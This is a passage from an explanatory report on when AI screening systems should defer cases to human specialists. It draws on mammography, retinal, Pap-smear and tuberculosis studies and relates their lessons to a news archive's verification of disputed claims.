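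Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if the software had cleared every examination it tagged as normal. The cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without the system, and radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer examinations to read. Among the 154,891 examinations tagged as normal in the AI group, radiologists had found 20 cancers and recalled 1,885 women who turned out not to have cancer.

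Careful readers might have found more than the 20 cancers. In the comparison group, radiologists found 25 among 107,164 examinations with the same tag, nearly twice the rate. The numbers are small, and the groups differed in which examinations doctors chose to read, but one possible explanation is that a "normal" tag makes readers less careful. If so, the number of cancers that readers find after seeing the tag is a poor guide to how many the machine would miss by itself.

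Sánchez describes a trial of an autonomous system that checks people with diabetes for retinal damage, with no specialist reviewing its results at the point of care. Among 900 people, the system had 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity.

### Referral in a Pap-smear experiment

In a Pap smear test for cervical cancer, a specialist examines collected cells for abnormalities. Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, trained two small neural networks on a public collection of 917 single-cell images and calculated what would happen if the system referred its least confident answers to a specialist. They compared the better network with the average of the two.

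The average was right on 97.3% of the cells and the single network on 96.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. But the average ranked its errors much better. With the cells sorted from most to least confident answer, the single network made its first error after 18.3% of the cells and the average after 72.8%. The average also had half the area under the risk–coverage curve, even though its confidence matched its accuracy less closely. Averaging lowers confidence where one network is sure and the other is not, so the result is some evidence that disagreement between models can help to rank errors.

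The 72.8% figure corresponds to about 668 cells without an error. If the researchers had fixed the threshold beforehand, the bound of Geifman and El-Yaniv would put the true error rate below about 0.45% with 95% confidence. But they found the threshold by looking for the first error, so the bound does not apply, and one confident mistake could have changed the figure substantially.

The curve also weights all errors equally. Over all the cells, the average missed 14 abnormal ones and raised 11 false alarms, while the single network missed 10 and raised 21. If a miss is more than 2.5 times as bad as a false alarm, the single network is better at full coverage. Albzour and Lam acknowledge this problem, and also that about three-quarters of their cells were abnormal, whereas most cells in real screening are normal. The study only calculated the results of letting the machine decide alone on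 the cells it keeps, and no specialist took part.

### Why these methods are harder to use beyond medicine

In screening, later evidence that comes from neither the machine nor the reader often shows who had cancer. The radiologists in PRAIM rejected 1,156 safety-net alerts, and nobody yet knows how many of those women had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues expect two to three years of follow-up to show whether the radiologists were right. Researchers can also run a new system on old images from women who were later diagnosed with cancer. Google's *How AI can improve breast cancer detection in the UK* reports that an experimental system identified 25% of the interval cancers that screening had missed.

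The news archive could do the same by storing each probe's label now and scoring it when a court rules or a forecast comes due. This would give it trusted labels on disputed claims, but only on those that a later event settles.

Screening also presents the same kind of case repeatedly, and when the cases change, researchers need new diagnoses to adjust the system. Dvijotham and colleagues tested their British and American mammogram model at an American centre whose patients it had not trained on, and its accuracy fell. They retrained the deferral rule on 8,783 examinations from that centre, including 139 with cancer. The combined system then found 6.9 percentage points more of the cancers than the centre's radiologists had, with 55% fewer readings. They report that as few as 40 local cases gave some improvement, but an archive that moves to a new kind of unanswerable claim would have no cases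 with known answers to retrain on.

Doctors are also useful for the deferred cases because they can order tests. In the first part of MASAI, radiologists recalled 189 of the 490 women in the riskiest 1%, and 136 (72%) of those recalled had cancer. The programme did not have to rely on the radiologists' suspicion, because a biopsy gave the answer. A fact-checker who answers from memory has no similar test to confirm their judgement.

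Sometimes doctors are no better than the machine on any group of cases that its score can pick out. Dvijotham and colleagues also tested CoDoC on chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Bangladesh, using five commercial systems that decide who needs a laboratory test for tuberculosis. For three of the systems, deferring some X-rays to a radiologist raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 points without reducing sensitivity. The other two were the most accurate and outperformed the radiologists by a wide margin. To find the most that any rule using the score could achieve for these two, the researchers fitted a flexible rule directly to the test cases. It did hardly better than the machine alone. They could establish this because everyone in the study had also had the laboratory test, which showed who was right when the radiologists and the machine disagreed.
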